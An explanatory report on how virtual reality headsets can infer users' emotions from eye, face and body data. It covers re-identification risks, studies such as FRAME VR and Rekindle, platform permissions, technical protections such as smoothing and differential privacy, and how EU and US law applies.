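A record of a user's emotions can still identify them after their name is removed. Head and controller movements reveal height and arm length, and the texture of the iris is about as distinctive as a fingerprint. Maynard and colleagues cite research that identified people from combinations of headset signals, including gaze. Another study they cite recognised people from gaze and motion together, and found that when only some signals are protected, users can still be identified from the rest. Sribabu and colleagues warn that facial movement can carry identifying information even without camera images.

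Suppose someone plays a fitness game under their own name, then uses the same headset to join an anonymous support group for people with depression. If one company receives data from both apps, it could compare the body measurements, movement patterns and gaze patterns in the two recordings. A match would attach the person's name to the support group recording and to every emotion a model inferred from it. Researchers have demonstrated the matching step, and people fear that companies will use it to build emotional profiles, but no case of this has been documented.

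Denying an app eye-tracking permission may not keep gaze private either. Many headsets save computing power by drawing the spot the wearer is looking at in finer detail than everything else. Maynard and colleagues showed that an app can use a side effect of this to estimate where someone is looking without requesting eye-tracking data. The average error was between 2.9 and 4.4 degrees on the Quest Pro and the Varjo XR-4, not much worse than the two to three degrees typical of headset eye trackers.

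This was a laboratory demonstration, and the team did not test whether the estimated gaze reveals anything personal. It would probably reveal more about attention than emotion, because the estimates do not include pupil size or facial movement, and gaze predicted emotion poorly in Yang and colleagues' tests even with pupil size added. But even rough gaze positions show which advertisements, people or topics someone repeatedly looks at.

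### A film that changed without most viewers noticing

A system can respond to a person's facial expressions without the person realising. Sribabu and colleagues built the film system FRAME VR to test whether a headset could choose scenes based on its wearer's reactions. They cut three short films from television episodes about restaurant inspections, showing mouldy burgers and flies. Between its opening and ending, each film played four of six possible scenes, always starting with the same one.

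When the viewer's nose or upper lip moved strongly, the headset played the least disgusting scene left, as rated by earlier viewers. When the movement was weak, it played the most disgusting scene left, and when the movement was moderate, it played one about as disgusting as the scene before. If it had no usable reading, it played the next scene in a preset order.

The 36 viewers, all women, each watched one film that responded to them, one with its scenes in a fixed order and one that replayed a stored order, usually an earlier viewer's. The headset had a usable reading for 51 of the 108 choices in the responding films, and in 36 of those the next scene moved in the intended direction. When asked whether any film had seemed to change in response to them, four of the 35 who answered said yes, six said no and 25 were unsure.

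These answers don't prove that people are bad at noticing such changes. Thirteen of the 36 responding films ended up in the same order as the fixed version, so those viewers had nothing to notice. Each person also saw each film only once and couldn't compare two versions. But headset users also couldn't compare versions of most films, shops and advertisements they might see, so they would rarely have a way to check for changes.

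It is also unclear whether viewers benefited. Of the 36 viewers, 23 found the level of disgust just right in the responding films, compared with 13 for each of the other two kinds. After the team adjusted for which film people saw and when, the advantage over the replayed films was 24 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to +50, which includes zero.

### Persuasion and pricing timed to a mood

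FRAME VR was meant to suit its viewers, but a company could use the same method to keep people watching for longer or to show an advertisement when they seem most likely to give in. Maynard and colleagues give the hypothetical examples of loan advertisements aimed at people with money worries and weight-loss advertisements aimed at people distressed about their bodies. Pricing by mood, such as charging more when a headset detects excitement, is even more speculative, and none of these studies tested it.

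The commercial motive is better documented. Researchers who evaluated seven popular VR devices and five third-party apps found that all of them appeared to track users and make money from the data by selling it or using it for marketing. The finding is about user data in general and doesn't show that any company inferred emotions.

Poor accuracy wouldn't protect users from this harm, because an advertiser can profit from a weak guess. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 users are worried about money, and a model flags 60% of them and 40% of everyone else. It flags 12,000 worried people and 32,000 others, so 27% of the flagged group are worried, compared with 20% of all users. The advertiser gains a little on average, even though the model is wrong about nearly three-quarters of the people it flags.

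### Monitoring at work and in training

According to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), patent records show Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are among the companies interested in collecting data on how people feel at work. A patent shows that a company wants to protect an idea, but not that it has built the product or used it on its staff.

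Research on virtual training has gone further in measuring emotion. In a study published in 2026, eleven active-duty police officers in Canada practised responding to a mental health crisis involving a virtual person with symptoms of early psychosis. The encounter could calm down or escalate depending on what the officers did. They wore a headset with the same kind of facial muscle mask that Nierula and colleagues used, and a wearable sensor for heart and skin signals.

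The officers' hearts beat faster during the exercise than before it, and skin conductance rose in most of them. Officers who drew their weapons in the scenario meant to end calmly more often showed negative valence, which the researchers estimated from facial muscles. Officers with high scores for de-escalation skills had heart rhythms that the researchers considered better adapted to the situation.

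The researchers describe these results as exploratory, and with eleven people, one or two unusual officers could produce such patterns. Drawing a weapon also takes effort and movement, which can change heart rate and muscle tension. The muscle that pulls up the corners of the lips was more active when officers reached the door than at the start. They were probably not happy at that point, so a model that treats this muscle's activity as a sign of happiness could easily mislabel their emotion.

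The police study was designed to test whether the measurements were useful, not to judge the officers. The fear is that an employer would use the measurements to judge officers, for example by marking down a trainee who handled the encounter well but whose face looked too tense. Trainees might then concentrate on controlling their faces instead of on the person in crisis. The study doesn't show either happening, but it does show that the equipment works with serving officers in a realistic exercise.

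### Exposure to other users

Avatars that copy the wearer's face have already revealed reactions that people didn't mean to share. For *Tracked but not trapped*, Xu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 32 people from an American university after they had tried several activities in a headset. In a shared space called Venues, another user made a joke and then remarked that one participant was laughing. "I forgot that he could see me," she said afterwards. She enjoyed the moment, but several others were embarrassed when strangers pointed out their smiles.

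Some participants found it tiring to manage their expressions. One described having to avoid looking annoyed or laughing too loudly, and another feared offending people because "my face will say something before my mouth does". These documented harms are mild, and they don't require an emotion model because other users interpreted the expressions themselves.

In a virtual reality study, showing facial expressions changed how people reacted when someone broke personal space norms (Wagner, 2026, *Facial expression disclosure affects how people react to personal space norm violation*). Face tracking may therefore affect how safe or awkward an encounter feels, as well as what it reveals about the people in it.

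An avatar can also show an expression the wearer didn't make, because face tracking such as Zhang and colleagues' sometimes registers movement in a resting face. Another user could take offence at a scowl caused by a tracking error, and the wearer might never find out why.

### Health inferences and wrong labels

Some eye and face signals are signs of illness, so an app that collects them for an avatar or a game could also infer information about the wearer's health. Munilla Garrido and colleagues describe research showing how a developer could hide puzzles in an innocent-looking game to get players to reveal health information. Maynard and colleagues list studies linking how people fix their gaze to neurological conditions, mental workload and personality. Those studies used ordinary screens, not headsets. The links are likely to hold in virtual reality, but the accuracy could differ.

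In Schmitz and colleagues' fruit game, a consumer headset picked up signs of Parkinson's disease from a few minutes of play. A company that acted on such results could reveal sick users' condition and harm healthy users, since most positive results would be wrong. These studies show that headset data can help distinguish known patients from healthy volunteers, but they don't show that an insurer, employer or advertiser has used the data in this way.

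Studies have often documented wrong emotion labels, but rarely their consequences. In FRAME VR, 21 of the 54 strong facial reactions came during scenes that viewers rated no higher than 2 out of 10 for disgust. Larger movements went with more reported disgust on average, but the correlation was only 0.34. The system also treated disgust as a sign that the viewer wanted relief, yet in seven cases the viewer said the scene had too little disgust. Even a correct label can therefore lead to the wrong decision, because people sometimes enjoy being disgusted or scared.

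Misreading a film viewer's emotions may lead to a scene they would rather not have seen, but a mistake in therapy could do much more harm. In Northeastern University's *Rekindle ignites player emotions for next-level VR immersion*, the game designer Casper Harteveld suggests that emotion tracking could improve virtual exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face what they fear, by measuring their stress instead of relying only on what they say. If the software mistook concentration for calm, it could make the next exercise too hard for a patient who had said they were frightened.

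### A game that shows players its guess

Harteveld's team has built a game that uses face tracking openly. *Rekindle* is set in a future where a regime erases memories of same-sex love, and the player plays a man trying to recover his. *Fostering Emotional Perspective-Taking* (Fan, Harteveld and Sivak, 2026) describes a version in which the player must make a fitting facial expression to collect each of ten memories. The team added this because some players of the original had rushed through the memories as if collecting coins.

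The game works as follows:

1. The player makes seven exaggerated expressions, and the software sets the strongest reading for each facial movement to 1. This adjusts the scale for people whose faces move less.
2. When the player reaches a memory, the software scores 21 emotions from 0 to 1, including blends such as "happily surprised".
3. A display shows the player these scores, with the strongest emotion in the centre.
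4. If that emotion is one the memory requires, the player can collect it. A police raid, for example, accepts anger, fear or a mixture of the two.

The game doesn't reveal which emotion it requires, so players have to think about how the character would feel. A moving wave shows how close they are.

A player of *Rekindle* can see the software's guess and change it by making a different face, which FRAME VR's viewers couldn't do. The software therefore serves more as a way to control the game than as a test of the player's feelings, and a wrong label only delays the player. However, a face made on purpose shows little about what the player feels. Fan and colleagues propose an experiment comparing this version with the original, but they have no results yet.

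The story also makes the data unusually sensitive. Fan told Northeastern University that a later version could change the plot if a player reacts to a friendly greeting at a bar with disgust instead of pleasure. To do that, the software would have to record how the player responded to a scene about same-sex attraction. Many players would not want others to see that record, especially if the software had misread their face.

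### What users know and accept

Xu and colleagues' participants weren't very worried about tracking in general, even after the researchers had explained which technologies the headset used. Many thought body data was less sensitive than an address or social security number. But when asked which kind of tracking they would switch off to protect their privacy, most chose facial expression tracking. They were afraid that companies would misuse the data and that other users would see their reactions. One worried that software could find out what people like "just because you're smiling more at some stuff".

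The participants may also have made this choice because they would lose little by it. They ranked face and eye tracking among the least important features for their experience, well below head and hand tracking. Someone who valued a lifelike avatar might decide differently.

Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, surveyed 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany about eye tracking in augmented reality, which adds computer images to a view of the real world. The survey described situations in which eye data revealed one of 11 traits, including stress, depression and sexual preference. For most traits, people's ratings were on average on the uncomfortable side of neutral. They were less uncomfortable with inferences about stress or alertness than about sexual preference or identity.

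People were more uncomfortable when friends, work contacts or the public could see the data than when it stayed on the device, and for work contacts this held for every trait. Sending the data to the app's cloud made no clear difference to their comfort for most traits, although outsiders may be able to reach a cloud service more easily. People were more comfortable with uses that benefited them. Germans were more concerned than Americans about most traits.

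Every situation in the survey specified what the data could reveal, so the results don't show how much that knowledge changed people's minds. The situations were also imaginary, and most participants had never owned augmented reality glasses. The 11 traits didn't include emotions. When the researchers asked about other worries with the glasses, 21 of 504 Americans and 12 of 511 Germans mentioned emotions, compared with 54 and 65 who mentioned health. People may care less about emotion data, or they may not realise that a headset could produce it.

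Bozkir and colleagues argue that users can't be expected to protect themselves by judging each app, since a service can look helpful while mainly collecting data to sell. They call for privacy protection built into the devices, clear information about how apps use the data, and possibly oversight by regulators.

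## Which technical protections work, and what do they cost?

Headset makers can withhold a signal from apps, process it on the headset and send out only the result, or alter it before passing it on. Most of these measures protect wearers much better from app developers than from the headset's maker. Researchers have mainly tested whether these measures prevent wearers from being identified, so there is little direct evidence that they hide emotions.

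### What the platforms let apps read

Meta's Quest Pro gives apps measurements but not the camera images. According to Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), the headset estimates gaze direction from the eye images and then deletes them, and Meta doesn't store them on its servers. An app has to ask the wearer before it can receive the gaze data. Meta's *Natural Facial Expressions Privacy Notice* (2025) sets nearly identical terms for face images and facial coefficients.

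According to Meta's *Movement SDK OpenXR API Reference*, an app receives a position, a direction and a confidence value for each eye, but no pupil size. For the face, it receives 70 coefficients, which are the 63 that researchers have used plus seven for the tongue. Eye and face tracking have separate permissions. Without the eye permission, the eight face coefficients that describe where the eyes point are invalid.

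These limits withhold some of the best evidence of emotion, since apps don't get periocular video or pupil size. But apps do get the facial coefficients, from which models can recognise at least posed expressions. So for a Quest Pro owner worried about emotion inference, the face permission probably matters more than the eye permission.

A permission controls whether an app gets the data, but not what the developer does with it. A developer who only wants avatars to smile still receives all the coefficients. Meta's developer policy prohibits some uses, such as combining a wearer's advertising ID with "device user data", but Meta states that it does not control how outside apps use, store or share gaze and facial data. If a friend tries on the headset under the owner's account, the owner's choice may also let the software process the friend's data, unless the friend switches the feature off.

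When a wearer gives one of Meta's own apps access to eye and face tracking, Meta's servers may process gaze data and facial coefficients, for example to animate the wearer's avatar for other users. Crash reports sent to Meta may also contain recent gaze data or facial coefficients.

According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), the Vision Pro doesn't share eye input with apps, websites or Apple. The operating system highlights whatever the wearer is looking at without telling the app, and the wearer selects it by tapping two fingers together.

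This strictness disadvantages some disabled people. *How do you get continuous eye-gaze coordinates on visionOS?*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes an attempt to adapt Dasher, a program that lets people with conditions such as cerebral palsy type by steering through a zooming alphabet with their eyes. Dasher needs a constant stream of gaze positions. Apple confirmed that the system doesn't release them and suggested tracking the head instead, which would not help someone who can move only their eyes.

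With visionOS 27, Apple made an exception for streaming. Some games run on a PC that sends the picture to the headset, and the PC can save bandwidth by sending fine detail only where the wearer is looking. An Apple engineer explained in *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?* that a streaming service can now receive approximate eye data in a process separate from the game. Apple reviews each service, and the wearer must give permission at the start of every session. In *Foveated Streaming with CloudXR using KRVR's native PCVR streaming app*, a developer asked for summaries such as gaze stability, and Apple answered that the eye data was only for streaming.

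Samsung's Galaxy XR runs Google's Android XR, where a running app must request separate permissions for low-precision eye tracking, precise gaze and face tracking (Android Developers, *Understand permissions for XR*). An app with the face permission can read blendshape coefficients (Android Developers, *Build with supported OpenXR extensions*).

Having separate permissions for low- and high-precision eye tracking is less useful than it looks. According to Unity's *Eye tracking and foveated rendering*, a game needs the high-precision permission even to draw the spot the wearer is looking at in finer detail. A wearer who wants smoother graphics therefore has to share their exact gaze with the game. Apple's streaming design offers a similar benefit without giving the game any eye data.

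Even a strict permission system can leak gaze, because Maynard and colleagues recovered it from a side effect of gaze-dependent rendering. They also built detectors that identify the attack from frame-rate statistics, and the best reached an F1 of 0.99 on a desktop computer. A headset maker could use similar detectors to screen apps for the attack.

### Keeping the processing on the headset

*Meta-Guardian* describes a prototype filter for Quest Pro apps. Developers add it to apps they build with Unity, a widely used game engine. It works in four steps:

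1. The software collects 14 readings, such as how far the brows are lowered and where the eyes point.
2. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, sorts the readings into states such as neutral, engaged, stressed or relaxed.
3. Depending on the result and the privacy settings, the software removes sensitive readings or lets them through.
4. Before any reading goes to a remote server, the wearer sees a prompt and can allow it, refuse it or share only some of the data.

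The team trained the network on 930 samples from a fast game, a set of emotional video clips and a calm, meditative scene. The team labelled each sample according to the activity and the reactions observed. It doesn't mention keeping each person's samples together when splitting them into training and test data, so the network may do worse on new people.

To test the filter, the team compared the average strength of more than 50 facial movements with the filter off and on. In all three scenes, the patterns were nearly the same with and without it, and functions such as avatar mirroring worked as before. The team considers this a success because the filter doesn't spoil the experience.

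The same result is a bad sign for privacy. Emotional cues in the face "remained detectable" with the filter on, so a developer could presumably still run an emotion model on them, though the team did not test this. The prototype shows that a filter can run inside an app, but not that it hides anything from an attacker.

The design also relies on the developer's honesty. A developer who wanted the data could leave the filter out, since the app already has permission to read the coefficients. The filter also depends on the headset's operating system being trustworthy, so it offers no protection from Meta. The team suggests that headset makers could build such filters into the firmware or drivers. That would stop a dishonest developer from bypassing the filter, but the maker would still control it.

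Another approach is to run the emotion model on the headset and send out only the resulting label. This withholds thousands of readings a second that might have identified the wearer or hinted at an illness. But a label such as "afraid" may be exactly what the wearer wanted to keep private, and it is easier to use than the recording because the developer needs no model to interpret it. If the label is wrong, nobody can check it once the recording is gone.

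Withholding the emotion label isn't always enough either. In FRAME VR, the film system that responded to disgust, the software picked the next scene based on the viewer's reaction. If the scenes came from a server, its operator could infer from a request for the mildest one that the viewer had probably reacted strongly. To keep the emotion private, the headset would have to store all the scenes and not report which ones it played.

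Other techniques protect recordings while a company trains a model. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the model. Secure multi-party computation lets several computers compute a result together without revealing their data to each other. According to *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality*, researchers have combined the two to estimate gaze direction without losing accuracy. A company could train an emotion model the same way, but the finished model could still infer the emotions of everyone who used it.

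### Smoothing and coarser data

A headset can also give apps a degraded version of the signal. Aziz and Komogortsev (2024) tested this in *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data*, using recordings of 38 people who explored virtual indoor and outdoor scenes in two sessions. They used a neural network to try to recognise each person from five-second segments of the recordings.

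Aziz and Komogortsev replaced each gaze reading with a weighted average of the previous 108 readings, which cover 1.2 seconds. This blurs the fast eye movements the network uses to recognise people, and correct identifications fell from 62.5% to 10%. They put the chance level at 2.6%, or one in 38, but they seem to have tested each model on only the nine or ten people left out of its training. Guessing among so few would be right about 10% of the time, so the averaging may have removed nearly everything the network could use.

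Smoothing delays the gaze signal. If a wearer glances from one button to another, and the weights fall steadily from the newest reading to the oldest, the smoothed gaze would cover half the distance after about 0.35 seconds and reach the second button after 1.2 seconds. That delay would hardly matter for a map of which shelves shoppers look at, but it would make quick selection by eye awkward. Aziz and Komogortsev chose the method because earlier work had found that it balanced privacy and usefulness well, and they did not measure selection themselves.

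Other researchers made gaze data less frequent and less precise, and added some noise. According to *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality*, this greatly reduced re-identification, while software that predicts where someone will look next still worked almost as well.

These methods could prevent identification and still leave emotion models most of the data they need, because those models seem to use slower signals than the ones that identify people. Niksa and colleagues' gaze model needed only about three readings a second, though it may have partly recognised the scenes rather than the emotions. Yang and colleagues' video model performed almost as well at two frames a second.

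Replacing the iris in eye images has a similar limit. *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* describes a method that swaps the real iris texture for a synthetic one without making pupil detection worse. This removes a feature that could identify the wearer, but the pupil, eyelids and surrounding skin stay visible.

### Differential privacy

Smoothing comes with no guarantee, since a better model might recover what it hides. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about one person. A procedure *M*, which includes some randomness, meets the standard if this holds for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one record, and for any set of possible results *S*:

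- Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

Changing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 0.1 it is about 1.1.

The Laplace mechanism is a common way to meet this standard. It adds random noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. The amount of noise depends on Δ, the most that one record can change the result:

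- published value = true value + Laplace noise of scale Δ ÷ ε
- standard deviation of the noise = √2 × Δ ÷ ε

Suppose an app requests the width of a wearer's pupil. The headset clips the reading to between 2 and 8 mm, so one reading can change the result by at most 6 mm. If the app requests the average over 100 wearers, one person can change the result by at most 0.06 mm.

| At ε = 1 | One wearer's reading | Average over 100 wearers |
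|---|---|---|
| Largest effect of one person (Δ) | 6 mm | 0.06 mm |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 8.5 mm | 0.085 mm |
| A half-millimetre response to a fright | One-seventeenth of the noise | About six times the noise |

The noise on a single reading is much larger than the pupil's response. Suppose a developer knows that a pupil is either 4 mm wide (calm) or 4.5 mm (frightened), with equal odds, and guesses which from one noisy reading. The guess would be right about 52% of the time. Averaging readings from 100 people would still show that a scene widened pupils, which could help a developer who wants to know how the scene affects an audience, but not one who wants to adapt it to a single wearer.

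Wearers also have to trust whoever collects the true readings and adds the noise. They would not need to if each headset added its own noise before sending anything. But the noise in an average over 100 people would then be 0.85 mm, ten times as much, and it would take 10,000 people to reduce it to 0.085 mm.

A headset also takes many readings, which a developer could average to remove most of the noise. At 90 readings a second, the noise in the average would shrink to 0.9 mm after one second and 0.12 mm after a minute if the pupil stayed the same width. The privacy guarantee weakens with each reading because the ε values add up, reaching 90 after one second. Keeping the total at 1 for that second would require noise with a standard deviation of about 760 mm in each reading.

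*Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* treats the similarity between consecutive eye readings as a central problem, because an attacker can use it to reconstruct the original signal despite the added noise. One solution adds noise to the signal's frequencies instead of to each reading. With ε below 1 (a lower ε means stronger privacy), a model could still identify the type of document someone was reading about twice as often as by guessing. That is useful for some research but far less accurate than using the original data.

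The closest measured evidence on gaze control comes from a game in which players aimed with their eyes while software added noise to their gaze data. The method, Kalεido, hides where someone is looking only within a limited distance, which it can match to the objects in view. It therefore needs much less noise than the pupil example, and its ε has a different meaning. At ε = 0.5, players' scores fell modestly and most still seemed to enjoy the game, but there were only 11 players, and they used a webcam, not a headset.

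Differential privacy doesn't hide what is true of people in general. If a published average shows that a scene frightens most viewers, anyone who knows that a person watched it can guess that the person was frightened.

A weaker standard, *k*-anonymity, only limits the chance of matching a released record to the right person to 1 in *k*. It has reduced identification from eye data to chance level while keeping the data useful for classifying documents. However, if ten people's records were indistinguishable but all ten people were afraid, the data would still reveal that each of them was afraid.

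### Protecting the eyes but not the movements

A protection can work well on one signal and still fail if the app receives another. Aziz and Komogortsev tested this by adding head and hand positions to the gaze data. They protected these positions with part of MetaGuard (unrelated to Meta-Guardian), which uses Laplace noise to disguise a person's height and arm span. They set ε to 1 for the head and 0.5 for the hands.

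| Gaze | Head and hands | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 75.0% |
| Smoothed | Original | 72.5% |
| Original | With noise | 48.9% |
| Smoothed | With noise | 40.8% |
| Smoothed | Not available | 10% |

Smoothing the gaze data gave almost no protection when the app also received the original movements. The results varied a lot between test rounds, so the difference between 75.0% and 72.5% means little, but the one between 72.5% and 10% is too large to dismiss.

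Protecting everything reduced identification, but only to 40.8%. MetaGuard hides body size, but people can also be recognised by how they move. Its noise didn't help for the hands alone, where identification was 54.4% with the noise and 42.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The 48.9% in the third row probably understates the risk, because the original gaze data alone gave 62.5%. Aziz and Komogortsev explain that nine of the network's eleven inputs carried noisy movements, so the network probably ignored the two that described gaze. An attacker could drop the noisy inputs.

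The study did not include facial coefficients, which may also identify people. An app that receives smoothed gaze data but unaltered facial coefficients can also still infer emotions from the face.

### Which protections stop the headset's maker?

Most of these measures act after the headset's own software has received the data, so they can't stop the company that writes that software.

| Protection | Does it stop an app's developer? | Does it stop the headset's maker? |
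|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Only if the wearer refuses | No |
| Operating system withholds gaze, as on the Vision Pro | Yes, apart from leaks | Only if the maker keeps its word |
| Filter inside the app, as in Meta-Guardian | Only if the developer uses it honestly | No |
| Emotion model on the headset, with only the label sent | Hides the recording but not the emotion | Only if the maker keeps its word |
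| Smoothing or noise added by the operating system | Partly, and mainly against identification | Keeps the original off its servers if the maker keeps its word |
| Noisy average from a trusted collector | Yes, for individual readings | No, if the maker is the collector |
| No camera, or a covered one | Yes, for that signal | Yes, for that signal |

Outsiders can check some privacy promises by watching what a headset sends over the network. Aziz and Komogortsev cite an analysis of 140 popular VR apps in which 70% of data transmissions were inconsistent with the app's privacy policy. Such checks can catch a company that sends data it promised not to send, but they can't show what its servers do with data that wearers agreed to share.

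Only a missing or covered camera protects wearers without requiring them to trust anyone else. Many people, like Xu and colleagues' participants, place little value on face and eye tracking and would lose little without it, but someone who types with their eyes would lose a way to communicate.

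## What does the law say about inferring emotions from headset data?

Headset software that infers emotions can be illegal in one place and almost unregulated in another. The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rules. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, and requires organisations that use it elsewhere to tell people. Stricter duties start in December 2027. The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, doesn't mention emotions, and most American state laws on body data were written to stop companies from identifying people, not from reading their moods.

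### What counts as emotion recognition in the AI Act

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Its definition of biometric data covers personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The term usually means data that identifies a person, such as a fingerprint, but the Act doesn't require this. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) names eye tracking, heartbeats and brain recordings as sources of such data.

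The definition leaves out physical states such as pain and tiredness. The Commission, the EU's executive body, gives the example of a car that tracks the driver's posture, face, eye closures and gaze to detect drowsiness, which doesn't count as emotion recognition. A game that tracks the same things to detect frustration does count, because the definition depends on the system's purpose rather than its sensors.

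Detecting an obvious expression isn't emotion recognition either. A broadcaster can count how often its newsreaders smile, and by the same reasoning a headset can copy a smile onto an avatar. The software becomes an emotion recognition system when it infers that the wearer is happy.

The law is less clear about whether mental effort counts as an emotion. A training exercise that adapts to mental load uses the same pupil signal as one that adapts to fear, and effort resembles tiredness in some ways and stress in others. The European Commission says "emotions" should be read broadly, and warns that a company can't avoid the rules by calling anger an "angry attitude". A developer who renamed fear "high cognitive load" would risk the same objection.

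### Which parts apply now

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition systems and are subject to strict duties.

| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
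| Duty to tell people | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

The EU AI Act's ban covers selling or using a system that infers emotions in a workplace or educational institution. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, it also covers recruitment and probation. The Act's stated reasons for the ban are that the systems are intrusive and that employers have power over staff, and schools over pupils.

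Medical and safety uses are exempt, but the exemption is narrow. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) exclude general monitoring of stress at work and systems meant to detect burnout or depression among staff.

The ban doesn't protect customers. A call centre can analyse callers' voices for anger, but not its employees' voices. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists emotion detection in an online language course as another use outside the ban, which suggests that the protection for education doesn't cover everyone who is learning something.

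Where emotion recognition is legal, the organisation using it must tell people that it is operating by the time they are first exposed to it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this duty also covers recordings analysed later, but the notice doesn't have to say what the system is for. A headset user could be told that an app reads emotions but not that it uses them to time advertisements, unless another law requires the company to explain.

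Makers of a high-risk system will also have to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight and declare its accuracy. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify how to split data into training and test sets. A maker might therefore declare the accuracy from a random split, although accuracy would probably be far lower on new people. The Act does require test data to represent the people the system is meant for, which would give a regulator grounds to object.

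Some systems on the high-risk list can avoid these duties if they pose little risk, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The European Commission describes profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health, interests or behaviour. Software that judges an individual wearer's mood would usually fit that description.

The EU delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Commission's examples, published on 19 May 2026, are also still a draft. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, and the guidelines won't be binding, although regulators will start from them. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin generally don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly.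 This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027.

### Why inferred emotion falls between categories in the GDPR

A use that the AI Act allows can still break the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including judgements about them. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. By the same logic, the label "afraid" on a user's account is that user's personal data, even if a model guessed it.

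The GDPR gives extra protection to listed "special categories" of data, which a company can use only with explicit consent or under another narrow exception. Emotions aren't on the list. Headset data can get this protection in three ways:

- **As biometric data.** The GDPR's definition, unlike the AI Act's, requires that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of someone. The company must also be using the data for that purpose. Gaze recordings can identify people, as Aziz and Komogortsev showed, but a game that uses them only to detect fear isn't trying to identify anyone.
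- **As health data.** This means data that reveals something about a person's physical or mental health. One frightened moment probably doesn't. Months of low mood might, and a score for Parkinson's disease does.
- **By revealing something else on the list.** In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as data about sexual orientation, because readers could work it out. A record of how a player of *Rekindle* reacted to a same-sex greeting could count for the same reason.

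These rules also cover inaccurate guesses. In a 2023 case about Facebook's collection of data from other websites, the Court held that the extra protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

A company needs explicit consent, or another special exception, to use a face scan to unlock an account. Oddly, it may be able to estimate anger from the same face on the weaker ground of "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its own interests against the user's. It would still have to tell users why it collects the data, collect no more than it needs and let them object. Users could also ask it to correct a wrong label.

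European regulators have mostly been hostile to emotion recognition. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban on inferring emotions, with exceptions for some health and research uses. In 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned companies that it hadn't yet seen emotion technology that complied with data protection law.

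In 2022, Hungary's data protection regulator fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000. The bank had used software to analyse recorded customer calls for signs of emotion so that staff could decide whom to call back. The regulator found that the bank hadn't properly informed its customers or weighed their interests. No part of the AI Act applied at the time, so the case shows that the GDPR can restrict emotion recognition even though it has no special category for emotion data.

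### American states protect identity, health and nerves

In the United States, the closest rules are state laws. Each protects a type of data, but emotion isn't one of those types.

| Law | What it protects | How it might apply to emotion data |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Iris and retina scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of face or hand geometry | Face tracking, if it counts as a scan of face geometry |
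| Washington, My Health My Data Act (2023) | Data linked to a person's physical or mental health, including health information inferred by algorithms | Heart readings, or an inferred condition such as depression |
| Colorado and California (both 2024) | Data from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system | Brain recordings, possibly skin conductance |
| Connecticut (2025) | Data from measuring the central nervous system | Brain recordings only |

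Illinois requires written notice and a signed release before a company collects the data. People can sue without waiting for a regulator and recover $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. In 2022 Snap agreed to pay $35 million to settle claims that its face filters, which track the face to place cartoon features on it, broke this law. Snap denied wrongdoing, and the settlement didn't resolve whether tracking a face is the same as scanning its geometry.

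A later ruling helps headset makers. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Illinois law didn't cover the numerical "face signatures" that Facebook had made from photographs of people who didn't use the service, because the signatures couldn't identify anyone. A headset maker could argue the same about blendshape coefficients, which describe movement and not the shape of a particular face. The argument would weaken if researchers showed that the coefficients reliably identify wearers.

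Whether neural data laws cover a headset's data may depend on the sensor and the state. Skin conductance depends on sympathetic nerves, which belong to the peripheral nervous system, so a sweat sensor arguably measures nerve activity. Those nerves also affect the pupil, but a camera measures only its width. California excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so fear guessed from a video of the face probably isn't neural data there. Colorado protects neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. Fear inferred from a brain recording could therefore be protected in California but not in Colorado.

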